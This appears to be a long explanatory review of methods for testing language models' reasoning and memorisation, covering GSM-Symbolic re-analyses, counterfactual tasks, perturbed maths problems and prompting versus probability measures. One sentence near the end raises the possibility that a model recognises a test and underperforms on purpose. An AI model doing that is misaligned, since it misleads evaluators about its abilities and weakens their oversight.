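One published template, about a child's toys, draws the total number of toys from between 100 and 500. The original question has 62, so the template cannot reproduce it. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in addition. From those results, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the template's calculations right 82% of the time with the template's numbers and 87% of the time with numbers closer to the original. This 5-point difference is nearly as large as the model's whole reported drop of 5.9 points, but it comes from a single template.

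Mirzadeh and colleagues had thought arithmetic errors were unlikely to explain the drop. They checked the calculations in Gemma2-9b's written solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% correct on the new versions. But if each problem took four independent calculations, these rates would leave 95.7% and 93.4% of problems free of arithmetic errors, a gap of about 2 points out of a reported drop of 8.

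Their argument is stronger for the questions with two added clauses, where the model got 97.1% of its calculations right. Even with six calculations per problem, arithmetic errors alone would leave 84% of the answers right. The model scored 42%, so most of its failures must have come from choosing the wrong calculations or from something else other than arithmetic. But the added clauses also make the problems harder to plan, and people who can reason fail more often on harder problems too.

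Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers written as digits in all the original and new questions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D, was 0.12, which means that at the size where the two cumulative distributions differ most, the share of numbers at or below that size was 12 percentage points lower in the new questions. They report a p-value below 0.001, but the test treats numbers from the same template as independent, the kind of error that their mixed model avoids. The shift is still real, because it describes the actual questions the models had to answer.

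They then added number size to the mixed model, measured as the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in a question. The earlier baker problem, with 24 rolls and 9 sold, scores 2.3, and the same problem with 240 and 90 scores 4.3. For each of the eight models that had shown a significant drop, the table gives the odds ratio for the new versions before and after this adjustment.

| Model | Accuracy, original → new (%) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio adjusted for number size | Still significant before correction for several tests? |
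|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60 → 40 | 0.23 | 0.31 | yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87 → 79 | 0.33 | 0.59 | no |
| Gemma-2b | 19 → 12 | 0.42 | 0.49 | no |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31 → 23 | 0.50 | 0.58 | no |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69 → 61 | 0.43 | 0.40 | yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36 → 27 | 0.50 | 0.66 | no |
| Mathstral-7B | 82 → 75 | 0.47 | 0.49 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55 → 47 | 0.49 | 0.45 | yes |

Four drops remained significant, but only Phi-2's did after the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The last column can mislead, because Gemma-2b's p-value crossed the threshold even though its odds ratio hardly changed. Larger numbers seem to explain little of its drop but much of Phi-3.5-mini's. The measure also leaves out fractions, decimals and the difficulty of the calculations.

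### How the drops changed with the prompt

The standard prompt gives a model eight solved examples before the question. Długosz and colleagues rewrote those solutions in four ways and retested the eight models. One version changed the wording, and another set out each solution under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two had the model write a short Python program, so that the computer did the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any of the four new prompts.

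- **Phi-2** still did much worse on the new versions when it explained its solution in words. When it wrote a program with brief comments, it solved 67% of the new versions and 63% of the originals. Długosz and colleagues infer that it could plan the solutions but was weak at arithmetic. Contamination could have contributed as well, if the model remembered intermediate results from the original questions and had to calculate them for the new ones.
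- **Gemma-2b** had a significant drop with reworded solutions but not with headings. They suggest that the headings helped it keep track of which number belonged to which object. The evidence for this is thin, because the gap closed largely through a fall on the original questions, from 21% to 12%, while accuracy on the new ones rose from 11% to 14.5%.
- **Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral** had a significant drop only with the standard prompt, and larger numbers did not clearly hurt them there. Długosz and colleagues attribute this to patterns learned in training.
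- **Llama-3-8B** solved 55% of the original questions with the standard prompt but only 21% with reworded solutions and 16% with headings, often giving no answer at all. They suspect that following an unfamiliar format interfered with solving the problem.

Długosz and colleagues present these explanations as hypotheses, since they did not look inside the models. They also acknowledge that a prompt may work better just because its format was more common in the training data. Their choice of models is another problem, because they retested only those that had already shown a significant drop. A group selected for large drops will tend to show smaller ones the next time, even if the prompt stays the same.

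All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is proprietary or recent. The new scores on the original questions differ from the published ones by up to 22 points, perhaps because of changes in the models or small differences in the prompts. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine the questions with added clauses, relevant or irrelevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues do not appear to have replied.

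### Whether the irrelevant clause was irrelevant

Chance cannot explain why accuracy fell when irrelevant clauses were added to the problems. Ivanova and colleagues found a significant drop for all 25 models, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 32 points. But the clauses may have been ambiguous, and a sensible reader might think they were meant to affect the answer.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of this idea. Apple had not released the questions, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses, 945 of which were usable. With all 945, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed drops close to those in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be irrelevant. On questions with those clauses, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from no drop. Better training since 2024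 can't explain this result for GPT-4o, because the researchers used a version from August 2024.

Some of the rejected clauses clearly affected the answer. One stated that three of a basketball player's baskets had been "confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". Others were easier to judge irrelevant, such as a remark that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before, since a careful reader would use the current price. The filter may therefore have removed some irrelevant but tempting clauses and kept ones that were easier to ignore, such as a remark that four of the boys in a group had sisters there. When Claude Opus did the filtering, it kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero.

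At least some of the original failures were clear mistakes. One question asks what Liam should pay "now" for school supplies and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The supplies cost $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. The new test has 117 questions and accuracy was near 95%, so the standard error is about 2 points. This makes the result strong evidence against a 30-point drop on clauses like those that passed the filter, but the test could easily miss a small effect. Giving the same questions to people would show which clauses a competent reader ignores.

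### Controls for a study of this kind

The changed problems should be as hard as the originals. Templates should draw numbers from a range around the original values, and researchers should check that both sets need the same number of calculations and produce intermediate results of similar size. They can also test whether people find the two sets equally hard, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM1k. When a test adds an irrelevant clause to a problem, a suitable control is to add an equally long clause with no number in it.

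Researchers should record every answer and compare each question with its own variants (a paired analysis). To expand the test, they should add new original questions before adding more variants of the old ones. At 90% accuracy, the standard error falls from 3 points with 100 independent questions to 1 point with 900, and GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions to draw from.

When researchers test many models, the p-value for a drop in any one of them should account for all the models tested. To show that models in general got worse, they need a joint analysis that doesn't count several versions of the same model as independent evidence. They should also report the size of the drop and its uncertainty beside each p-value, because a 7-point drop that narrowly misses significance is different from no drop.

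Researchers who test alternative prompts should choose them in advance and use them with every model, including those that showed no drop the first time. For each prompt, they should report accuracy on the original and new questions separately. An alternative prompt can close the gap by raising accuracy on the new questions or by lowering it on the original ones, and only the first suggests that the original prompt kept the model from showing an ability it had.

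## Changing the rules so that the familiar answer is wrong

A model that has memorised a question can still answer it correctly after a light rewording, because the old answer is still right. A counterfactual task removes this advantage by changing one rule of a familiar task so that the usual answer becomes wrong. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic, which uses base 10, but 100 in base 9. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so nine is written as 10. The right-hand column, 7 + 2, comes to nine, which leaves 0 and carries 1. With the carried 1, the next column is 2 + 6 + 1, which also comes to nine and gives the remaining digits, 10.

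Asked for 27 + 62 in base 9, a model that recalls the usual sum answers 89, and a model that applies the new rule answers 100. If the question were only paraphrased, both would give the same answer. Other wrong answers are also informative. For example, 90 would suggest that the model used base 9 in the first column and base 10 in the second. The test works only if the new rule changes the answer. In base 11, 27 + 62 is still 89, because neither column reaches eleven, so a model could ignore the new rule and still be right.

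### Eleven familiar tasks under new rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) applied this design to 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, logic, drawing, music and chess. They gave four commercial models a default version of each task and one or more counterfactual versions, with the changed rule stated in the prompt.

A model might fail only because it misunderstood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, a much easier question under the same rule. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. The number after 28 is 30, so a model that answers 29 has not understood the rule. The table shows how GPT-4 did on four of the tasks when prompted to think step by step.

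| Task | Changed rule | Accuracy, usual rule (%) | Accuracy, changed rule (%) | Comprehension check, changed rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98 | 39 | 90 |
| Predicting a program's output | Positions in a list count from 1, not 0 | 74 | 25 | 91 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 99 | 83 | 97 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting places | 88 | 54 | 100 |

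Across the 11 tasks, the models scored much lower under the changed rules but usually better than chance. In the chess task, half the openings were legal, so GPT-4's score of 54% was hardly better than guessing. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

GPT-4 failed at base-9 addition much more often than misunderstanding the rule would explain. If it had handled each of the two columns as accurately as the comprehension check, about 90%, it would have got about 81% of the sums right (0.9 × 0.9). This is a rough estimate, because some of the check questions may not have required any carrying.

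The programming results show why the new rule has to make the familiar answer wrong. When GPT-4 wrote programs for the fictional language that counts from 1, its success rate fell from 87% to 68%. But many ordinary Python programs also pass the tests under the new rule. On the 53 problems where ordinary Python programs would fail, GPT-4's success rate fell from 82.5% to 40.5%.

Familiarity explains GPT-4's accuracy in different bases better than difficulty does. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16. When GPT-4 answered without working step by step, it got 82% of sums right in base 8 and 63% in base 16, but 23% in base 9 and 38% in base 11. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 9 could be harder than base 10 because its sums have more digits on average, but GPT-4 did better in base 8, where sums are longer still.

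GPT-4 could also do base-9 addition much better than its initial score of 39% suggested. Its accuracy rose to 48% with one solved example in the prompt and to 88% with 16. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the gains were levelling off while a gap remained, but a model with no general grasp of addition would be unlikely to improve so much from 16 examples. The examples may have reminded GPT-4 of a procedure it knew or taught it part of a new one, and we can't tell which from the scores. Wu and colleagues also suggest that people could adapt to the new rules if they had enough time, but they did not test people.

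Later models have done much better on tasks of this kind. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared common tasks with rare variants that are no more complex. GPT-4 correctly joined the first letters of seven words 76% of the time, but the second letters only 3% of the time. It decoded messages correctly 82% of the time when every letter had moved one place along the alphabet and 76% when the shift was three places, but only 2% when it was two. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. It scored 100% on first letters and 99.9% on second letters. GPT-5.4's small drop on scrambled competition problems, described earlier, also suggests that newer models can follow unfamiliar instructions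 well.

Near-perfect scores can hide an effect of familiarity. o1-preview sorted words into reverse alphabetical order about as well as into alphabetical order. When the researchers made the lists harder by using only words that begin with "i", it did substantially better on alphabetical order. It also used far more reasoning tokens to form acronyms from words' second letters than from their first letters, even though it got almost all of both right.

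### Small edits that keep or break the method

Ordinary column addition still works in base 9, once the solver carries at nine instead of ten. A more demanding test changes a problem so that the usual method no longer works. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds write two new versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, the set of competition problems introduced earlier. The students changed as little of the text as possible. Both versions have new answers, but the original method still solves the "simple" version and fails on the "hard" one.

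In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the problem asks for the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now sit in the middle, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten wrong attempts, it reduced the problem to the original one and answered 1/12.

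| Accuracy (%) | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard edits. o1-mini's accuracy fell by 16 percentage points, which is too much to be chance, since its score on 279 problems has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The drop might be due to greater difficulty, because Huang and colleagues designed the hard versions to need more advanced skills and say that this set is more difficult. Typical edits raise the degree of a polynomial or make a number too large for trial and error.

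The errors are therefore better evidence of recall than the scores are. On problems where a model failed the hard version but solved an easier one, Huang and colleagues attribute about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. Both estimates are rough because they come from reading only 20 errors. Models seldom repeated a whole memorised answer. For 15 of the 18 models, the original problem's answer accounted for less than 10% of the errors on the hard set.

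One of o1-mini's failures shows how narrow this kind of error can be. The original problem asks for all the integers that satisfy an equation, and the edited one asks for the smallest. In five of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation but then listed every solution, as the original problem had asked.

Huang and colleagues' clearest sign of memorised problems comes from MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics. They used problems from both the public training set and the separate test set of MATH. On problems from the training set, MetaMath solved 32% of the originals and 7% of the simple edits. On problems from the test set, it solved 5% and 8%. The simple edits need the same method as the originals, and the score dropped only on problems the model could have trained on, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop.

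Huang and colleagues then showed each model the original problem and its solution before the edited one. Nearly all the models improved on the simple edits. On the hard ones, the large commercial models corrected 24% to 40% of their earlier errors, but they also failed many problems they had solved before. For most models the net gain was under 5%. The original solution gave the models useful mathematics but sometimes led them to copy a method that no longer worked.

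A program can also change the answer by reversing the problem. *REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) hides one number in a problem, supplies the original answer and asks for the hidden number. The earlier baker problem would become "A baker makes some rolls, sells 9 and has 15 left. How many did she make?" The answer changes from 15 to 24, and a model that still gives 15 may be repeating a memorized answer.

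Zhao and colleagues tried this with 20 open models on six benchmarks, and it did not consistently make problems harder. On the 2025 AIME competition, Gemma3-27B's score rose from 16% to 44%, while a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model's score fell from 42% to 29%. Small problem sets and low starting scores may explain some of the large gains. A change in the average score is therefore weak evidence about memory here, and researchers need to look at which wrong answers the models give.

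### Paraphrases paired with changed numbers

Paraphrasing a problem and changing its answer are more useful tests together than alone. A model that has memorised only the exact wording may fail the paraphrase. A model that recognises the problem more loosely can pass the paraphrase but will give the old answer when a number changes. A model that computes the answer should pass both tests.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, used such pairs to investigate whether models compute the answer internally or remember it when they solve school mathematics problems without writing any working. They gave 250 GSM8K problems, in English and ten other languages, to three models that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. For each model and language, they kept the questions that the model had solved without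 working in at least one of ten attempts. They then paraphrased each question and, separately, changed one number in it.

The table gives results for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. A question counts if the answer in the left-hand column appeared in any of ten attempts.

| Share of questions (%) | English | Japanese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old answer after a number changed, no working | 32 | 47 | 37 |
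| Old answer after a number changed, with working | 20 | 26 | 22 |
| Correct answer to the paraphrase, no working | 81 | 85 | 83 |
| Correct answer to the paraphrase, with working | 99 | 98 | 92 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models remember some answers but mostly compute them. How often the models gave the original answer probably overstates their use of memory, because that answer was still correct for about 10% of the changed questions. Counting the best match in ten attempts also gives a model ten chances to produce the original answer.

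A model that guessed would also rarely repeat the old answer, so a low rate of old answers doesn't prove that the model computed the new ones. Accuracy on the new answers is a more direct measure. The paraphrase scores may exaggerate the effect of rewording, because the models had solved some of the chosen questions only once in ten attempts and might have missed those in another ten even with the wording unchanged. Asking the original questions again would show how much of the fall from 100% to 81% in English was due to the paraphrase.

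### Shuffled alphabets and the problem of counting

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees that "a b c" changes to "a b d" and makes the same change to "p q r s", which gives "p q r t". The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 beat people on most of the four sets of analogy problems they tested, which included letter strings, and came close on the rest. They argued that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in large language models.

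Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected that similar problems might be in the training data. They put the alphabet in a new order, which begins:

x y l k w b f z t n j r …

In a reordered alphabet where w comes after k and n comes after t, "x y l k" can change to "x y l w", and the same change turns "b f z t" into "b f z n". A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet would answer "b f z u". GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on such problems.

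Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell also shuffled the alphabet and, in another version, replaced the letters with symbols such as % and &. They gave the problems to both people and GPT models. Mitchell reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that people solved the new versions about as well as the originals, while the models did substantially worse.

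The human results are an important control because they show that the new problems were not much harder for people who could see the analogy. They do not show that the problems were equally fair to a language model. People can easily find the next letter by looking back at a printed alphabet, but a model might fail at this step even if it has identified the relation between the strings.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu argued in their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), that solving a problem with a shuffled alphabet requires a model to work out each letter's position, and language models are known to be bad at counting. They also pointed out that some of their original tests were new, including a set of number grids on which GPT-3 had beaten people, so memory was an unlikely explanation for those results.

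They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Some problems involved moving a letter one place in the alphabet, and others involved moving it two places, which makes counting more important. About 200 people solved six problems each. People did significantly better than GPT-4 without code, but did not differ significantly from GPT-4 with code. GPT-4 chose when to use code and used it only to find the letters' positions, so it still had to work out the analogy itself.

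The two versions of GPT-4 also differed in how much reasoning they wrote out. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code typically wrote out its reasoning at length. This difference could explain some or all of the improvement, since writing out reasoning often helps models with problems that have several steps. Testing a version that could write out its reasoning but not run code would have distinguished between the two explanations.

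The comparison with people is also imprecise. GPT-4 with code answered only 120 problems, while GPT-4 without code was given 600, because the researchers had to score the long answers from GPT-4 with code by hand. Its score could therefore have a standard error of up to 4.6 percentage points. When it refused to answer, the researchers repeated the problem until it answered.

Whether counting should matter depends on the claim. If the claim is only that GPT-4 can recognise an analogy, counting is a task demand, and removing it gives a fairer test. But to solve letter-string problems in any alphabet by itself, GPT-4 must be able to find the letters too. Researchers could use a comprehension check like the one Wu and colleagues used, asking which letter comes two places after k in the new alphabet, then look at analogy problems only where the model had answered such questions correctly.

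Lewis and Mitchell also varied the number grids and a set of analogies between stories. In most cases, people again handled the changes better than the GPT models did. Losing one's place in a shuffled alphabet cannot explain failures on stories, so the counting argument is at most a partial reply to the criticism.

### The same task with a likely or an unlikely answer

Changing a rule makes a task less familiar, but can also make it harder. In a second set of experiments in *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and varying how probable the correct answer was as English text. They reasoned that a model trained to predict text would favour likely sentences even when only one answer is right.

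The researchers used GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate the probability of each sentence, then built sets of likely and unlikely sentences. In one task, the model had to decode a message in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet. The instructions and the code were the same for both sets, and the encoded messages were about equally improbable. GPT-4's accuracy differed widely between the two sets on this task and two others that used whole sentences, but only slightly on a task with acronyms.

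| Task | Accuracy, likely answer (%) | Accuracy, unlikely answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a message shifted by 13 letters | 51 | 13 |
| Putting reversed words back in order | 97 | 53 |
| Translating from Pig Latin, a children's word game | 83 | 28 |
| Joining the first letters of seven words | 76 | 67 |

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which combines how well an answer fits the input with how likely the answer was to begin with:

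P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

If a model had fully mastered the code, the first factor on the right would be zero for every answer but the correct one, and the second would not affect the result. If the model is unsure, it can favour a more likely sentence that fits the coded letters less well. Suppose the coded letters fit "owl" 20 times better than "own", but "own" is 1,000 times more likely at that point in the sentence. The model would then favour "own" by 50 to 1.

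To test this, McCoy and colleagues took a set of ordinary sentences, changed one word in each, and encoded them. In a question about whether people were building "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". It also decoded "beige" as "big" in a sentence about a "beige responsibility", and "otters" as "others" in one about a plan to work with otters. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the ordinary word more often than the correct one. The researchers could predict which wrong answers they would get, as Pfungst could with the horse Clever Hans.

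Most of GPT-4's wrong answers were close to the right ones, so it was clearly using the coded text. Its mistakes do not show that it had memorised the sentences or could not decode at all. But its accuracy on ordinary sentences partly reflected good guessing, so someone decoding a password or a list of unusual names could expect worse results than that score suggests.

Training for reasoning reduced the problem but did not remove it. In the 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues found that o1-preview decoded 92% of the messages with the most likely answers and 47% of those with the least likely. On this task and three others, it also tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. They suggest that the bias could enter as the model writes its working or as it chooses between possible solutions. One remedy they propose is to pass such steps to ordinary code, whose output does not depend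 on how likely the text is.

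## Changing how the answer is collected

Most of the tests described so far guard against crediting a model with an ability it doesn't have. The opposite error is to conclude that a model lacks an ability when something else about the test made it fail. To check for this, researchers can keep the question the same and change how they collect the answer, for example by having the model choose between two answers instead of writing its own.

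Developmental psychologists face the same problem with infants. Poor coordination may explain why Piaget's infants did not search for the hidden toy. Tests that record where infants look require much less coordination, and they have revealed early knowledge of words. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) cites a finding that infants of six to nine months, who cannot yet talk, look towards objects that someone names. A test that required speech would miss this knowledge.

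Hu and Frank distinguish task demands from difficulty. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the sums harder, while presenting the same sums as stories or pictures changes the task demands. A test with fewer task demands is therefore not necessarily more lenient.

### Asking for a judgement or reading the probabilities

Researchers often test a model's grammar by asking it which sentences are acceptable. To answer, the model has to understand the question and report a judgement, as well as know the grammar. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares this method with reading log probabilities directly. It uses six models that are now several years old, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series.

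One task tested whether models favored "arrow" or "interview" as the last word of "The archer released the …". The direct method compared the probabilities the model gave the two words after that text. The prompted methods put the same text inside a question about which word was more likely to come next. A model whose answers perfectly matched its own predictions would give the same result either way. Other tasks were to predict the last word without options, judge single sentences and compare pairs of sentences.

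The direct method nearly always gave the best results. Prompted answers agreed less with the probabilities as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a poor score on prompted judgements does not prove that a model has failed to learn a rule of language.

Hu and Frank then asked which models lose the most from extra demands. If weak models simply lacked the abilities, they should do equally badly on every version of a test. If they had abilities that the test was hiding, the gap between versions should be largest for the weakest models. Hu and Frank compared two versions of tests for four abilities:

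| Ability | Version with more demands | Version with fewer demands |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a pattern of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right answer and the tempting one |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Read the word's probability after the passage |
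| Recognising grammatical sentences | Say which of two sentences is more grammatical | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned. The gap was generally smaller in larger models, though it hardly changed with size in the Pythia family. The relationship with size was significant for word prediction (p = 0.005), digit patterns (p = 0.009) and grammar (p = 0.046), but not for tempting answers. The grammar result would not be significant with a Holm–Bonferroni correction for the four tests, which would set its threshold at 0.025. They also tested ten checkpoints of OLMo 7B on digit patterns and word prediction. Its performance improved earlier in training on the versions with fewer demands.

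Guessing may explain part of the gap in the first two rows of the table. A model that picks at random between two answers is right half the time, but one that writes random answers is almost never right, so the gap would be largest for models with no ability at all. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting price for the coat is $3, but the right one is $1.50. On problems of this kind, small models slightly favoured the right answer over the tempting one but strongly preferred other answers to both, so their scores when choosing between two answers are poor evidence that they could solve the problems.

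The other two comparisons avoid this difficulty because both grammar tests have two options and both word-prediction tests measure the probability of the same word. Word prediction gives the most secure result, although its less demanding version is also the task the models were trained on.

### Reading the model's internal activations

Hu and Levy suggest that if language models have a competence distinct from performance, it may lie in their probabilities, with answers to prompts as the performance. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) tested the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen-7B. Besides prompting the models and reading their probabilities, they used probing, which means training a simple classifier to detect some property from a model's internal activations, in this case whether a sentence was acceptable.

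On syntax, the average score was 97% with probing and 56.1% with prompts, and the score based on probabilities fell in between. Probing and prompting are scored differently, so their scores are only roughly comparable. Chat training improved the prompted answers about grammar but barely changed the probing results, which would be expected if it mainly taught the models to report what they already encoded.

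He and colleagues propose probing as a reliable standard for competence, but the classifier may learn some of the grammar itself from its labelled examples. They therefore trained the same classifier on random vectors, one for each sentence, and lowered the probing score if it did well on those too. This control can catch a classifier that exploits accidental patterns in the dataset. But random vectors contain no information about the words in a sentence, so the control can't rule out a classifier that learns the grammar from such information. Van Duijn and colleagues add that a model may not use information that a probe can decode. Changing the relevant activations and checking whether the model's answers change would give stronger evidence.

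### Newer models that do better when asked

By 2026, some models did better when asked directly than their probabilities suggested. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on the use of emphasis. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a natural reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

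When Pasternak compared the probabilities models gave to two sentences, every model did better than chance. The small models did worse when asked for a judgement, but the largest Gemma 4 model, when shown both sentences, chose the right one up to 95.3% of the time, far above its score from probabilities. Asking for a yes or no about one sentence at a time generally worked less well.

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) makes a similar comparison in 101 languages. Its pairs test subject-verb agreement, as in "Many details remain" and "Many details remains". The table gives average accuracy for the largest post-trained model tested in each model family.

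| Model | Comparing probabilities (%) | Asking which sentence is correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 79.2 | 57.3 |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 74.6 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 78.1 | 68.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.1 | 82.3 |

Before post-training, Gemma 4 scored 85.6% by probabilities and 84.4% when asked. Post-training lowered both scores, and the probability score fell much further. This suggests that the model did not learn to express its knowledge, even though its final result looks as if it had. Some of the fall in the probability score may come from the format. Chen and Jumelet scored the post-trained models inside their chat templates, where an isolated sentence may be unusual output, so reading probabilities can also impose its own demand on a model.

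Some research still follows the older advice to prefer probabilities. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026), for example, cites Hu and Levy's findings to support using them. For a post-trained model from 2026, it would be safer to report both measures. The two newer studies also have limits, since they tested only open models with at most 35 billion parameters and didn't let the models reason at length before giving judgements.

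### Anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers often consider whether a language model passed a test without having the capability, as a student might by cheating. They rarely consider whether a model failed despite having the capability, as a student might from anxiety. Millière and Rathkopf call this imbalance a sign of anthropocentric bias, which means judging models by human standards without good reason to think those standards apply.

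One form of the bias is to assume that failure always shows a lack of ability. Another is to dismiss a success because the model reached it differently from a person. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if people use a different method.

Unequal test conditions can make models look worse than people. In one study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, people did better than language models at matching subjects with verbs across nested clauses. The people got instructions, training and feedback, while the models got none. When Andrew Lampinen later put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

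A limit on computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it produces a word. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about putting glow sticks in jars, in which someone "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more. Caps on the length of written answers can cause similar failures. A refusal scored as a wrong answer is also weak evidence about ability.

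Millière and Rathkopf call a task demand genuine if it lowers performance, and auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability under test. An experiment can show whether a demand lowers performance, but whether it is auxiliary depends on which ability people claim the model has. Answering questions about grammar is separate from using grammar correctly. But if a company sells a model as a proofreader, its customers need it to find mistakes when asked, so it isn't enough for the model to assign higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones.

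### When an excuse for failure can be tested

The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this use of the distinction between performance and competence. Hu and Levy quote his 2023 argument that when language models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". A person who misreads a complicated sentence may recover with more time, but Katzir argues that more time and resources do not help a language model. Evidence from reasoning models weakens this argument. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experiment in which a model did better on difficult mathematics and science questions when it could write more reasoning before answering.

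If researchers can attribute every failure to task demands, no result could count against a claim of competence. To make such an explanation testable, they have to predict which change of format will restore performance and say in advance what result would count against the explanation.

| Proposed reason for the failure | Change that should help | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
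| The model knows the grammar but handles questions about it badly | Compare the probabilities of the sentences | The probabilities are no better than chance |
| The model sees the analogy but loses its place in the shuffled alphabet | Print each letter's position beside it | The model still gives wrong answers |
| The model runs out of room for its working | Raise the limit on answer length | Accuracy stays the same |

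In Chen and Jumelet's results for languages with very little text online, the post-trained models in the table averaged only 62.5% by probabilities, where chance is 50%, so difficulty with questions could not be hiding much knowledge. Adding a sentence before each test item to name its language raised accuracy, especially in these languages. Chen and Jumelet recommend writing that sentence in the tested language. Across all 101 languages, however, an English sentence helped nearly as much, raising the six models' average from 78.3% to 80.1%, compared with 80.6% for one in the tested language.

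Pasternak suspected that models seldom produce bold or capitals unprompted, and that this distorts the probabilities of sentences containing them. A model that only has to choose between sentences in its prompt doesn't need to produce the emphasis, so he predicted that stranger markings would lower the probability scores more than the choice scores. In a second experiment, he replaced the usual markings with random strings of punctuation. Both kinds of score fell, but the choice scores fell less, even after he accounted for their different starting points. Choosing significantly outperformed probabilities in 12 of the 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from 5.

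This experiment made the suspected obstacle worse. Pasternak could also try to remove it by putting emphasised words in the text before each test sentence, so that more emphasis would be less surprising. If his explanation is right, the probability scores should then rise towards the scores for choosing. If they didn't, that would count against it.

If a model recognises a test or underperforms on purpose, its failure does not show that it lacks the capability, and changing the format may not restore its performance.

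When a new format restores performance, it may have supplied the ability or made guessing easier. Researchers can check by giving the same format to a model that should lack the ability, such as a very early checkpoint, and seeing whether that model still fails. They should also choose the format on one set of questions and report results on another, because trying 50 formats and keeping the best will usually show some improvement by chance.

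## Training on some kinds of problem and testing on others

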